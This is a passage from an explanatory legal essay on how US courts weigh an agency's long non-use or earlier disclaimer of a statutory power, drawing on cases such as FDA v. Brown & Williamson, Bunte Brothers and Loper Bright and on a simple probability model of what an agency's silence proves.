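# An agency's long non-use or earlier disclaimer of a power as evidence that it lacks the power

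## Unused powers, disclaimed powers and how courts read old statutes

A government agency has only the powers that a legislature gives it, usually by statute. Sometimes an agency claims that an old statute gives it a power that it has never used or previously said it lacked. If someone challenges the claim, a court has to decide how much that history counts against the agency.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food, medicines and medical devices, made such a claim over cigarettes in August 1996. It issued a rule that barred sales of tobacco to anyone under 18, required shops to check photo identification for buyers under 27, and banned outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or public playground. The FDA relied on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which defines a "drug" to include any article other than food that is "intended to affect the structure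 or any function of the body" and defines "device" in nearly the same words. Nicotine calms, stimulates and addicts smokers, and the FDA had evidence that manufacturers designed cigarettes to deliver it in active doses. The agency concluded that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it.

Those words had been in the statute for 58 years, and the FDA had never applied them to ordinary cigarettes. Its officials had repeatedly told Congress that they could not, unless a seller made health claims for the product. The FDA's predecessor had taken the same position in 1914 under an earlier statute. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, observed that the majority did not deny that the definition, read literally,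 covered cigarettes. The justices disagreed about what else should count, and much of that disagreement was about the agency's own past.

### How a statute gives an agency power

An agency is a public body that carries out the law in some field, such as air pollution or fisheries. It can make rules that bind whole industries, but only with authority granted by the legislature. Lawyers call such a grant, whether to an agency or a president, a *delegation*.

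Delegations differ in how much they leave open. Chief Justice John Roberts described the usual forms in the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Congress sometimes lets an agency define a term. For instance, it exempted certain paid companions of elderly or infirm people from parts of federal labor law and left the Secretary of Labor to define who they are. It may also empower an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or it may use a flexible term, as when it directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate power plants if the agency finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". The 1938 Act works mostly through broad definitions, which the FDA applies to one product after another.

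Legislators write broad definitions because they cannot list every case, and the words they choose often cover much more than the case that prompted them. The 1938 definition is an example. The 1906 law covered medicines listed in the United States Pharmacopoeia and substances meant to cure, mitigate or prevent disease. It did not cover slimming products, because their sellers did not present them as treatments for any disease. The FDA drafted new language to include what it called "antifat remedies", and its witnesses told Congress that the definition was broad. Breyer argued from this that a legislature that delegates in such broad terms should expect that the agency may one day use them in ways nobody foresaw.

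Every judge in the case thought the words had limits. Breyer conceded that the definition of "device", read literally, might include room air conditioners and thermal pajamas. But he found a limit elsewhere in the text, which implies that a "drug" must act chemically in the body. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote for the majority, thought it extremely unlikely that Congress in 1938 had meant to include an industry as important as tobacco without any discussion. But she accepted that this could not settle the matter, because the law is what Congress enacts, whatever its members mainly had in mind.

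Both opinions therefore allow that a statute can apply to things its authors never considered. This is compatible with the principle, which Roberts repeated in *Loper Bright*, that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment. For example, the word "vehicle" meant roughly the same thing in 1880 as it does today, and it covers cars. Cases are hard when people disagree about whether an agency has applied the old meaning to a new object or introduced a new meaning. Lawyers then use the agency's past conduct as one clue.

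### Non-use, disclaimer and reversal

Agencies leave behind several kinds of record, and arguments about them often slide from one kind to another.

*Non-use* is an agency's failure to exercise a claimed power over a long period, whatever the reason. A recent example involves tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" imports, among other things. Presidents had long used IEEPA for sanctions and similar controls. None had used it to impose a tariff until 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026).

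An agency may leave a power unused because its lawyers doubt that it exists, because a different statute does the job, because the politics are bad, or because it never met the problem. The weight of non-use as evidence therefore depends heavily on whether there was an *occasion for use*, meaning a time when an agency that had the power would have had reason to use it. Some presidents between 1977 and 2025 wanted tariffs, but they had other statutes available, including one from 1962 that recent administrations used for steel, aluminum and cars, and one from 1974 that they used for Chinese goods. Someone defending the 2025 tariffs could say that those statutes explain the earlier non-use. A critic could answer that those statutes have strict limits, and that a president who believed he held an unlimited power would have been tempted to use it instead.

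A *disclaimer* is an agency's statement that it lacks a power. Agencies usually give reasons for a disclaimer, and a court can examine them. Some disclaimers are conditional: they depend on facts that may change. Breyer gave the example of an agency that disclaims power over a substance "unless it is treated as a food", which concedes nothing about the agency's power once people start to eat the substance. If a disclaimer is unconditional, and officials deny that the legislature ever gave them power over the subject, new facts cannot easily revive the claim.

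The distinction is hard to apply. In 1963 FDA officials wrote that tobacco sold without therapeutic claims did not meet the statutory definitions. Breyer read this as a conditional statement about proof, since the agency could not then show that manufacturers intended the effects of nicotine but could by the 1990s. O'Connor read the same decades of statements as essentially unconditional, and she could cite an FDA commissioner who had told a congressional hearing that regulating cigarettes was a matter for Congress. Officials' testimony over thirty years was inconsistent, and each justice could find support in it.

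In a *reversal*, an agency acts on one reading of its statute and then gives it up. The EPA did this twice with the phrase "stationary source". The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act made states with poor air require permits for new or modified major stationary sources of pollution. If each smokestack or boiler is a source, replacing one can trigger the permit conditions. If the whole plant is the source, its owner may install new equipment without meeting those conditions as long as total emissions do not rise, as though a single bubble enclosed the site. The EPA had used the plantwide reading in an earlier program. It rejected that reading for states with poor air in 1980, then brought it back in 1981 after a new administration took office.

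A record like the EPA's supports quite different inferences than half a century of silence does. EPA officials had acted on the plantwide reading, so the record can hardly show that they never thought the text allowed it. At most it shows that they found the text open to argument and that their policy changed with the administration. The tobacco record contains decades of non-use, with disclaimers throughout, and then a change of position in the 1990s. Treating all of this as one long "practice" can give the silence weight that only the disclaimers deserve.

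### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

The fight over the EPA's bubble also led to *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), in which the Supreme Court set out the two-step test that governed disputes about agencies' readings of statutes for forty years. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, that answer bound both the court and the agency. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency gave it, even if the judges would have read it differently.

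Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a gap in a statute can be an implicit delegation to the agency that administers it. He argued that agencies know their fields and, unlike judges, answer to the public through an elected president. He thought the EPA was still entitled to deference despite its changes of interpretation, because an agency has to keep reconsidering its interpretations to make rules responsibly.

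Under *Chevron*, an agency's contrary history counted little against it once a court had found the statute unclear. That history could still defeat the agency's claim at the first step, where the court asked whether Congress had already answered the question. The majority in the tobacco case applied *Chevron* and stopped at that step, because it concluded from the Act as a whole, and from later tobacco laws passed against the background of the FDA's disclaimers, that Congress had.

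Over the years the justices added exceptions to *Chevron*. In 2015, for example, they declined to apply it to a question of deep "economic and political significance". They last deferred to an agency under it in 2016. *Loper Bright* ended the doctrine in a dispute over a new burden imposed under an old law. A 1976 fisheries statute allows regulators to make fishing boats carry observers who collect data. It expressly requires some fleets to pay for the observers but has no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service had once paid for the herring observers itself. A 2020 rule allowed it to make boat owners pay up to $710 a day, which it estimated might cut their annual returns by as much as a fifth. Two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*.

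The Supreme Court considered only whether to keep *Chevron*, which it overruled, and did not decide who should pay for the observers. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts reviewing agency action to "decide all relevant questions of law". He wrote that ambiguity is often an accident of drafting and does not imply that Congress meant the agency to resolve it. Every statute has a best reading, and a court must find it. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law.

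Courts still give agencies' readings some weight. Where a statute delegates discretion, a court must respect the delegation and enforce its limits. On any question of meaning, a court may also look to the agency's view for guidance, as the justices had explained in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The weight of that view depends on the care and quality of the agency's reasoning and on whether the agency has been consistent. Roberts added that readings issued at about the time of enactment, and held steadily since, may be especially useful. That idea goes back to at least 1827, and an 1878 decision gave the practical reason that the officials who first applied a law had often drafted it. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, *Loper Bright* overstated its case, since the opinion itself endorsed this older, milder kind of deference.

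The change mostly hurts agencies that claim a power late. Such an agency's reading is neither old nor consistent, and a court no longer has to accept it merely because it is reasonable. If the agency once disclaimed the power, its opponents can now present the disclaimer as the more consistent interpretation and ask the court to look to it for guidance. Non-use alone fits the test less well, because Roberts wrote of interpretations that officials *issued*, and an agency that never considered a power issued none. He also cited the government's longstanding practice as an aid to interpretation, and a lawyer could describe fifty years of abstention as a practice, but that description is persuasive only if the abstention reflected a view of the law.

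### Clear-statement rules and the major questions doctrine

A *clear-statement rule* bars a court from finding a certain power or effect in a statute unless the words grant it clearly. A merely plausible reading fails, and sometimes even the best reading is not enough. The *major questions doctrine* works this way for executive powers of vast economic and political significance, requiring "clear congressional authorization". Judges disagree about whether it is a true clear-statement rule or only a presumption about what Congress likely meant. An agency's history matters under the doctrine because the justices are warier of what they called in 2014 an "unheralded power", one newly found in a statute long in force.

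In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but it left the standing of the major questions doctrine unsettled. Roberts applied the doctrine and found it "telling" that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result with ordinary tools of interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought the authorization clear enough to satisfy it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, counted four opinions that embraced the doctrine, each in a different way. The Regulatory Review's *Seeing the Trees, But Ignoring the Forest* (2026) called the long non-use a good point in a hard case. On the other side, it listed the breadth of the word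 "regulate" and the one earlier occasion when similar words, in IEEPA's predecessor, had supported major tariffs.

Judges and scholars have taken four main views of what an agency's long non-use or earlier disclaimer of a power shows. The first is that it is evidence of what the statute means, since officials who had the power would probably have noticed it and used it. The second is that it can settle the matter if the legislature later passes laws that build on the agency's position and so adopt it, which lawyers call *ratification*. The third is that a court should demand clearer words from the legislature before it accepts an agency's claim to a newly discovered power. The fourth is that the history shows little, because legislatures write general words for problems they cannot foresee, and agencies ordinarily use a power in a new way because a new problem has arisen.

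## Long silence as evidence that a power was never given

Officials read their own statute more often than anyone else, and they usually want the powers it offers. When none of them has used a supposed power for decades, a likely explanation is that they did not think they had it. Similarly, if a colleague has for years walked past a half-empty company car park in the rain, she probably has no permit to park there. A court can therefore count long non-use against an agency without a special rule for agencies. It treats the non-use as evidence of what officials believed, and their belief as evidence of what the legislature gave them.

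Courts already drew inferences of this sort from what agencies *did*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norwegian Nitrogen Products Co. v. United States* (1933), an importer of sodium nitrite challenged an increase in the duty from 3 cents a pound to 4.5. The Tariff Act of 1922 allowed the president to change duties after an investigation by the Tariff Commission, which had to give interested parties a reasonable opportunity "to be heard". The importer said this entitled it to see everything the Commission had gathered, including its American competitors' costs, and to cross-examine the investigators. The Commission, which had promised the American manufacturers secrecy, refused.

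Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Court, looked at how the Commission had run its other investigations. It sometimes published costs under a number or letter, sometimes as averages, and sometimes not at all, but never in a way that let readers identify the producer. Cardozo took this as strong evidence of the kind of hearing that the Act required. He added that no practice can override a statute whose commands are plain, but that where the words are doubtful, a consistent practice should stand unless there are "very cogent reasons" against it. He gave most weight to the practice of the officials who first had to make the statute work.

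### The candy case

Eight years later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to something an agency had never done. Bunte Brothers, a candy manufacturer in Illinois, sold some of its candy there in "break and take" packages, in which chance determined how much the buyer got. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had barred such packages from interstate trade and had issued orders against about 120 of Bunte's competitors. Manufacturers in other states therefore could not sell such packages in Illinois, while Bunte could. The FTC ordered Bunte to stop.

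The Commission's 1914 statute prohibits "unfair methods of competition in commerce" and defines commerce as trade among the states or with foreign nations. The Commission argued that the statute covered a sale within one state if the sale put interstate competitors at a disadvantage. An appeals court disagreed and set aside the Commission's order, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

Justice Felix Frankfurter first reasoned that nobody speaking ordinary English would describe a sale within Illinois as a method of competition in interstate commerce. When Congress regulated local activity to protect interstate trade, it normally said so, as it had in the National Labor Relations Act. He was willing to read the section more broadly only if the purpose of the Federal Trade Commission Act would otherwise fail. For a quarter of a century the Commission had not claimed power over local sales, and Frankfurter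 took that as a "powerful indication" that it could enforce the Act effectively without such power.

Frankfurter drew a second inference from the same silence. An established practice can help show how far general words reach, and he wrote that a failure to assert a power, by "those who presumably would be alert to exercise it", is equally significant, citing *Norwegian Nitrogen*. This inference concerns what powers the officials thought they had. The argument about enforcement shows only that the Commission could manage without the power, and Congress may well grant powers that an agency can manage without. Later courts took up the second argument, and Chief Justice Roberts relied on it in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling.

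Two further facts made the Commission's silence stronger evidence that it lacked the power. In 1935 it had asked Congress for express authority over transactions "affecting" commerce, and Congress had not given it. The Commission evidently wanted the power, so indifference probably does not explain its earlier inaction. Its best legal argument, which rested on the *Shreveport* case of 1914, had also been available from the start. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the Interstate Commerce Commission to correct a railroad's local rates when they discriminated against interstate traffic.

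Frankfurter found the argument weak in any case. The same trains and crews carry local and interstate traffic, so a regulator can hardly control one without affecting the other. Unfair competition is a much looser idea. The Commission's report for 1939 listed 31 types of it, from bribing a customer's employees to selling below cost. Power over all of these at the local level would have reached a vast number of small businesses, and Frankfurter thought so large a step should wait for "a clearer mandate from Congress". That demand for clearer words is a separate ground for the decision and would apply even to an agency with no history.

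Justice William O. Douglas dissented, with two colleagues. He thought an unfair method was "in" interstate commerce if it directly injured people engaged in that commerce, wherever the seller was. He also disputed the history, noting that in 1921 the Commission had relied on *Shreveport* to argue in court that it could control some local activities. An appeals court gave that view some support in 1926, and no court denied the power until 1939. Frankfurter replied in a footnote that the Commission's counsel had made the 1921 argument, in a case where the Commission itself had made no finding of discrimination against interstate trade, and that the 1926 case concerned a grain market through which interstate trade flowed. He added that the Commission itself did not claim any contrary practice.

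Douglas also answered that the history would be irrelevant even if the power had gone unused for years. "Mere nonuse does not subtract from power which has been granted", he wrote, and an agency may have many practical reasons to wait. He thought the 1935 request showed only that people had doubts about the power, and could not help resolve them.

Frankfurter had already accepted that disuse cannot take away a granted power, so that part of the dissent does not rebut his argument. Douglas's factual points are stronger. A lawyer for the Commission had thought of the broad reading within seven years of the Act, so at least one person at the agency had seen the power there. And a careful agency might well ask for clearer language even if it believed the existing language was good enough. But the Commission knew of the argument in 1921 and did little with it for most of two decades, although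 it was bringing cases against interstate sellers of all sorts of goods. The record is better evidence of serious doubt inside the agency than of a settled belief that it lacked the power.

### Gas leases and bank directors

The Natural Gas Act of 1938 gave the Federal Power Commission authority over the interstate transport of gas and its interstate sale for resale, but exempted "the production or gathering of natural gas". Ten years later the Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line Company, whose pipelines ran from Texas to Michigan, transferred leases on about 97,000 acres of gas land in Kansas to a new company. Panhandle planned to distribute the new company's stock to its own shareholders. The leases covered an estimated 12% of Panhandle's reserves, which the Commission had relied on when it allowed Panhandle to expand. The Commission ordered a halt while it investigated.

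In *Federal Power Commission v. Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line Co.* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commission could not stop a transfer of gas leases. Justice Stanley Reed, writing for the Court, relied mainly on the Natural Gas Act's exemption for production and gathering, since leases are an essential part of production. Before Congress passed the Act, the Commission's own solicitor had told a House committee that a similar bill did not attempt to regulate production or gathering facilities. Reed also relied on the trial court's finding that gas companies had traded leases freely and that the Commission had never claimed a right to regulate those trades. He took the Commission's failure to use "such an important power" for more than ten years as a sign that it did not believe the power existed.

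Justice Hugo Black answered this in a footnote to his dissent. The finding rested on affidavits from an early stage of the lawsuit. More importantly, according to the Commission, companies had previously traded leases to consolidate their reserves and improve service, and no trade like Panhandle's had come up before. If that is right, the ten years included many lease sales but perhaps none that the Commission would have wanted to stop. Reed's inference depends on treating all lease sales as alike. But in 1965 the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover a sale of leases in proven reserves whose gas would go to other states, and it distinguished *Panhandle* as a case about undeveloped leases and gas sold within one state.

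The U.S. Supreme Court's *BankAmerica Corp. v. United States* (1983) did not raise this difficulty, because the conduct in question had been common and public for over 60 years. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law of 1914, forbids anyone to sit on the boards of two or more competing corporations above a certain size, "other than banks, banking associations, trust companies, and common carriers". In 1975 the government sued several people who each sat on the boards of both a bank, or its holding company, and an insurance company that competed with the bank in real estate lending. The government argued that the exception covered only pairs of banks, for which the Act had separate rules, while the defendants argued that it covered any pair that included a bank.

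Justice Byron White, dissenting, illustrated the ambiguity with an imaginary law against owning two or more cars "other than Fords", which might or might not allow someone to own one Ford and one Chevrolet. Chief Justice Warren Burger, for the majority, did not find the Act ambiguous. He thought that "two or more corporations other than banks" naturally means that none of the corporations is a bank, and that the government's history confirmed this. The government had never before sued over a shared directorship between a bank and an insurer or asked anyone to resign from one, though the trial court found that about 40% of the country's insurance directors also sat on bank boards. The Justice Department and the FTC shared enforcement, and Congress oversaw them both. Burger found it difficult to believe that all three would have overlooked such an open practice if they had thought it illegal.

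Burger also had some direct evidence, since the FTC had interpreted the section in a 1950 report as not covering these pairings. He also worried that the thousands of people who had served on both kinds of board, relying on the common understanding, might now face civil suits. That concern is about fairness and would apply equally if everyone had misread the Act from the beginning, so it doesn't help show what Congress meant in 1914.

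White called the 60 years of inaction the "most appealing argument" for the majority's result and agreed that it suggested the government had not previously read the statute as it now did. But he pointed out that agencies often change their interpretations and that courts often approve the change. In his view, even if the government had expressly adopted a contrary interpretation, courts would at most have given the new one less deference than usual.

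### Why disuse does not destroy a power

Frankfurter wrote in *Bunte Brothers* that authority Congress has actually granted "cannot evaporate" because an agency fails to exercise it. Nine years later the FTC benefited from that principle in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Commission had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and an appeals court had issued a decree enforcing the order. The producers filed the compliance reports the decree required. In 1947, about four years later, the Commission demanded further, much more detailed reports. It relied on section 6 of its statute, which allows it to require "special" reports from corporations.

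Morton Salt and one other producer refused, arguing that the Commission had never before used section 6 to check compliance with a decree. They could also cite statements by the Commission's own officials that gave some support to a narrower reading. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that long disuse "well may call for close scrutiny" of whether a power exists. But he wrote that an agency neither loses a power by leaving it unused nor gains one by exercising it unchallenged. He found the words of section 6 clearly broad enough and upheld the demand.

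Jackson's remark about scrutiny is consistent with his remark about dormant powers because the first concerns proof that a power was granted and the second concerns whether a granted power can be lost. Suppose the colleague who walks to work finds that her old contract includes a parking permit. Her years of walking do not cancel the permit, though before she found the contract they gave everyone a good reason to think she had none. Similarly, non-use can lower a court's confidence that Congress granted a power when the statute's words leave room for doubt, but it no longer matters once the court is satisfied that Congress did grant it. If powers expired through disuse, officials could also repeal part of a statute by inaction, and only the legislature can repeal a statute.

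Strong evidence that a power was given can outweigh even a long silence, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957). Du Pont, which made paints and fabrics for cars, had bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949 under a section of the Clayton Act that restricts purchases of another company's stock. In the previous 35 years it had never used the section against a supplier that bought into its customer, and the FTC said in a 1955 report that the section did not apply to such purchases. Justice William Brennan nevertheless held that it did. The section prohibited purchases that might reduce competition between the two companies, restrain commerce in some community, or tend to create a monopoly, and only the first of these requires the companies to be competitors. One of the senators who managed the bill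 had explained that Congress added the other two to cover companies that did not compete.

Brennan wrote that the Commission's failure to act was not a binding interpretation, and Burger quoted him in *BankAmerica* before ruling the other way. Each justice thought the text favored the side he ruled for, as did the majorities in *Bunte Brothers* and *Panhandle*. No majority in these cases rejected a reading it would otherwise have preferred because of the agency's silence, so the cases are good authority for treating silence as supporting evidence but weak authority for giving it more weight than that.

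### How much a silence is worth

A little probability theory shows what the strength of the inference depends on. Call *n* the number of occasions for use, and *q* the chance that an agency holding the power would use it on any one of them. If the occasions are independent, the agency stays silent through all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An agency that lacks the power is almost certain to stay silent, so in that case the probability is close to 1. Let *p* be the probability that a court would give to the power's existence before it considers the silence, on the basis of the text and everything else. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability afterwards is

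*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a harbor agency may by statute "secure the safety of the port". It now says that these words allow it to close the port before a storm, which it has never done. Closure is expensive, so assume that an agency with the power would use it in only one in twenty serious storms (*q* = 0.05). Assume also that, judging by the statute alone, the power is as likely to exist as not (*p* = 0.5). If the port has been through 25 serious storms, the probability that an agency with the power would never have used it is 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28. The probability that the power exists then falls from 50% to about 22%. After only two such storms, it would fall to about 47%.

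The calculation does not depend on the number of years. If the 25 storms came in a single decade and the two storms in half a century, the shorter silence would still be much better evidence. The table shows how the result varies with the number of occasions and the agency's readiness to act, starting from even odds in each case.

| Occasions without use | *q* = 0.5% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
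| 2 | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| 10 | 49% | 37% | 10% |
| 25 | 47% | 22% | under 1% |
| 50 | 44% | 7% | under 1% |

Judges cannot measure *q*, and these percentages are not estimates for real cases. But the arguments in the cases correspond to parts of the formula. Frankfurter's remark that officials would be "alert to exercise" a power implies that *q* is high. Burger stressed that shared directorships were widespread and public, which means that *n* was very large, and with enough occasions even a small *q* produces a strong inference. In his *Panhandle* footnote, Black in effect argued that *n* was close to zero.

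The starting probability also matters. If the text alone makes a court 90% confident that the harbor agency has the power, 25 occasions when the agency didn't use it lower that to about 71%, and the agency should still win. This is roughly what happened in *du Pont*, where the justices found the text clear enough to outweigh 35 years of inaction.

The formula favors the agency's opponents by assuming that an agency without the power will almost certainly stay silent. Agencies sometimes claim powers they do not have, particularly under vague statutes. If the harbor agency would have closed the port without authority in one storm out of fifty, its silence through 25 storms is weaker evidence that it lacks the power, and the probability that it has the power falls only to about 31%. If it would have acted just as often without the power as with it, its silence does not change the probability.

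### Other explanations for silence

The most common innocent explanation for an agency's silence is that it had no occasion to use the power. The problem may be new, or it may have existed for years without anyone at the agency knowing about it. Counting occasions requires care, since most of the gas leases that changed hands before 1948 may not have been occasions to use the power.

An agency may also lack money or evidence. Jackson noted in *Morton Salt* that agencies leave even undoubted powers unused for lack of money or because more urgent work comes first. In 1963, the FDA lacked the evidence it needed to act on cigarettes. Constraints like these reduce *q*. If the harbor agency had so little money that it would have acted only once in 200 storms, its silence through 25 of them would leave the probability that it has the power at about 47%. An opponent can respond by pointing to what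 the agency did elsewhere. The FTC pursued about 120 candy companies in interstate trade, so a lack of money doesn't convincingly explain why it didn't pursue local ones.

Political reluctance is harder to assess. Officials who depend on the legislature for their budget may avoid a fight with a powerful industry even if their lawyers tell them they have the power to act. Reed assumed that long disuse is more revealing when a power is important, because an agency would be more eager to use an important power than a trivial one. But important powers also provoke more opposition. An agency could use a minor power freely for decades and never dare to use a major one under the same statute. Its disuse of the major power would then be weaker evidence that the power was never given than disuse of the minor one would have been.

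An agency sometimes leaves a power unused because another statute, or another section of the same one, serves the same purpose. The salt companies argued that the Commission should have used section 9, which allowed it to send investigators, copy documents and issue subpoenas. This argument worked against them, because if section 9 was such a good tool for checking compliance, the Commission had little reason to try section 6 before. As with the older tariff statutes, this explanation is weaker when the alternative is more limited than the claimed power.

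The formula also assumes that the occasions are independent, and often they are not. An agency's lawyers may decide in its first year that it lacks a power, and their successors may repeat the advice for decades without rereading the statute. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some such cause would have kept the harbor agency silent in every storm even if it had the power. Then 25 unused occasions reduce the probability that it has the power to about 33%, rather than the 22% given by the simple formula. More storms in which the agency stayed silent would lower the probability only a little further, and never below about 23%.

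In *BankAmerica*, two agencies and Congress had each had the chance to read the Clayton Act differently, which makes a shared mistake less likely, although each may have relied on the others. If their shared reading came from an early legal opinion, that opinion is evidence, and possibly good evidence, because it was written close to the time of enactment. But a court should then weigh that opinion on its quality and count it only once, even if the agency followed it for sixty years.

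## When the legislature builds on a disclaimer: the FDA and tobacco

A court that infers a lack of power from an agency's silence treats officials as witnesses to what their statute means. A disclaimer can matter in another way if the legislature acts on it. Suppose a school's caretaker tells the governors that his contract does not cover the swimming pool, so they hire a pool attendant and write rules for her. Years later he rereads the contract and notices that it covers "all buildings and grounds". Even if he misread it the first time, the governors can reasonably reply that they have since made arrangements on the understanding that the pool was not his responsibility.

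Ratification is the legal version of this reply, and *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* is the best-known case in which an agency lost because of it. A majority of the Supreme Court held that Congress, through six tobacco laws enacted from 1965 onward, had adopted the FDA's earlier view that the agency had no power over ordinary cigarettes. The dissenters thought that Congress had not adopted that view, and that it depended on facts that had since changed.

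### The rule and the problem of a ban

The FDA proposed its rule in August 1995 and received more than 700,000 comments, more than it had ever received before. It found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 people in the United States each year and that 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before age 18. Besides the age limit and the restrictions on billboards, the final rule prohibited free samples, packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes and most vending machines. It allowed only black-and-white text in most print advertisements and required every pack to carry the words "A Nicotine-Delivery Device for Persons 18 or Older".

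That label reflected the agency's legal theory that nicotine was a drug and the rest of the cigarette was a device for delivering it, because both were "intended to affect" the body. The FDA relied on its powers over devices, which were more flexible than its powers over drugs. One section allows it to restrict the sale of a device when there cannot otherwise be "reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness".

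The tobacco companies' main objection to this theory was that an effect is "intended" under the Act only if the manufacturer claims it for the product, and cigarette makers had long since stopped making such claims. The FDA answered that the companies knew what nicotine did, designed cigarettes to deliver it, and sold them to people who smoked for its effects. Justice O'Connor assumed for the sake of argument that the FDA was right about "intended", so the Court never decided whether the officials who disclaimed the power had read the definition correctly.

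O'Connor reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them. The Act forbids interstate sales of any device that is "dangerous to health" when people use it as its label suggests. It also requires the FDA to sort devices into three classes, and the agency may approve a device in the riskiest class only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe. The FDA had just documented at length that tobacco was unsafe. But Congress had repeatedly passed laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, and in 1965 it had declared a policy of protecting commerce as far as it could while still informing the public. O'Connor concluded that cigarettes did not fit into the Act.

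The FDA answered that a ban would do more harm than regulated sales, because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal or turn to a black market. O'Connor replied that the Act required the agency to compare the benefits and risks of *using* a product. The agency could not plausibly count continued smoking as a health benefit in a rule meant to reduce smoking.

Justice Breyer found the majority's argument curious. If the Act required a ban, he wrote, one could just as well conclude that the FDA had power over cigarettes and had to ban them. He also denied that the Act required a ban, since its section on banned devices says only that the agency "may" act. In his example, unregulated smoking kills four people in a thousand, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban leads to two deaths because of the black market. An agency that had to choose the ban would cause twice as many deaths as it would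 by regulating. He thought the FDA would surely have a choice if the product were a popular and mildly addictive sleeping pill. *Reading a case closely*, LSU Law's annotated edition of the opinions, questions the comparison because, according to its study notes, the FDA has phased out dangerous drugs gradually but has never kept one on sale for fear of a black market.

This dispute does not depend on the disclaimers. O'Connor's argument about a ban combines the text of the 1938 Act with the obvious premise of the later laws, and it would work the same way if the FDA had never commented on tobacco. That makes it hard to tell how much the disclaimers contributed to the result.

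The lower courts had disagreed about which question to ask. A trial judge in North Carolina asked whether Congress had clearly meant to *withhold* power over tobacco, and upheld most of the rule. Judge Widener, writing for a divided appeals court in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation v. Food & Drug Administration* (1998), said a court should instead ask whether Congress had meant to *grant* that power, because agencies have only the powers that Congress delegates. Disclaimers count for more under Widener's question, because an agency that has to show a grant must also explain why it denied for so long that the grant existed.

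### What the FDA said and what Congress did

The table lists the main disclaimers alongside what Congress did at about the same time. The six tobacco laws the majority counted are in bold.

| Date | What officials said | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | The FDA's predecessor says it has no power over tobacco unless sellers make therapeutic claims | Rejects a 1929 bill to extend the 1906 drug law to tobacco |
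| 1963 | FDA enforcement staff write that tobacco without such claims does not meet the Act's definitions | Passes none of three bills to put "smoking products" under the Act |
| 1964–65 | The Surgeon General says that the laws governing the FDA give no authority over cigarette labels or advertising; an FDA deputy commissioner says that it has no jurisdiction over tobacco "unless it bears drug claims" | Lets a fourth bill fail; **1965** law requires a warning on packs and forbids any other health statement there. **1969** law strengthens the warning and bans broadcast advertising |
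| 1972 | Commissioner Charles Edwards says that cigarettes for "smoking pleasure" are beyond the Act and that only Congress can ban them | Removes tobacco from a different agency's powers in 1976 |
| 1977 | Commissioner Donald Kennedy says that cigarettes are not a drug unless vendors make health claims | |
| 1980 | Commissioner Jere Goyan says that the FDA has no jurisdiction over cigarettes as devices, as companies customarily market them | |
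| 1983 | Assistant Health Secretary Edward Brandt says that Congress has reserved the regulation of tobacco to itself | **1983** law requires regular reports on tobacco addiction; **1984** law revises the warnings; **1986** law extends similar rules to smokeless tobacco |
| 1988 | Commissioner Frank Young says that it "doesn't look like it is possible" to regulate tobacco under the Act | Passes none of three bills to give the FDA the power (1987–89); **1992** law ties some grants to states to a ban on sales to minors |

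Congress mostly reacted to agencies other than the FDA. In January 1964, a week after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes cancer, the Federal Trade Commission proposed health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Congress asked it to wait and then passed the 1965 law, which required a milder warning and temporarily stopped agencies from requiring anything more. When the restrictions were about to expire in 1969, the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission both proposed new rules, and Congress legislated again. About a year after a court decided that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate high-tar cigarettes as hazardous substances, Congress took that power away in the 1976 law.

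The FDA's disclaimers covered only tobacco that companies sold simply for smoking or chewing, not cigarettes as such. In the 1950s it successfully used the Act against two cigarette brands whose sellers made health claims, including Trim Reducing-Aid Cigarettes.

### The petition of 1977

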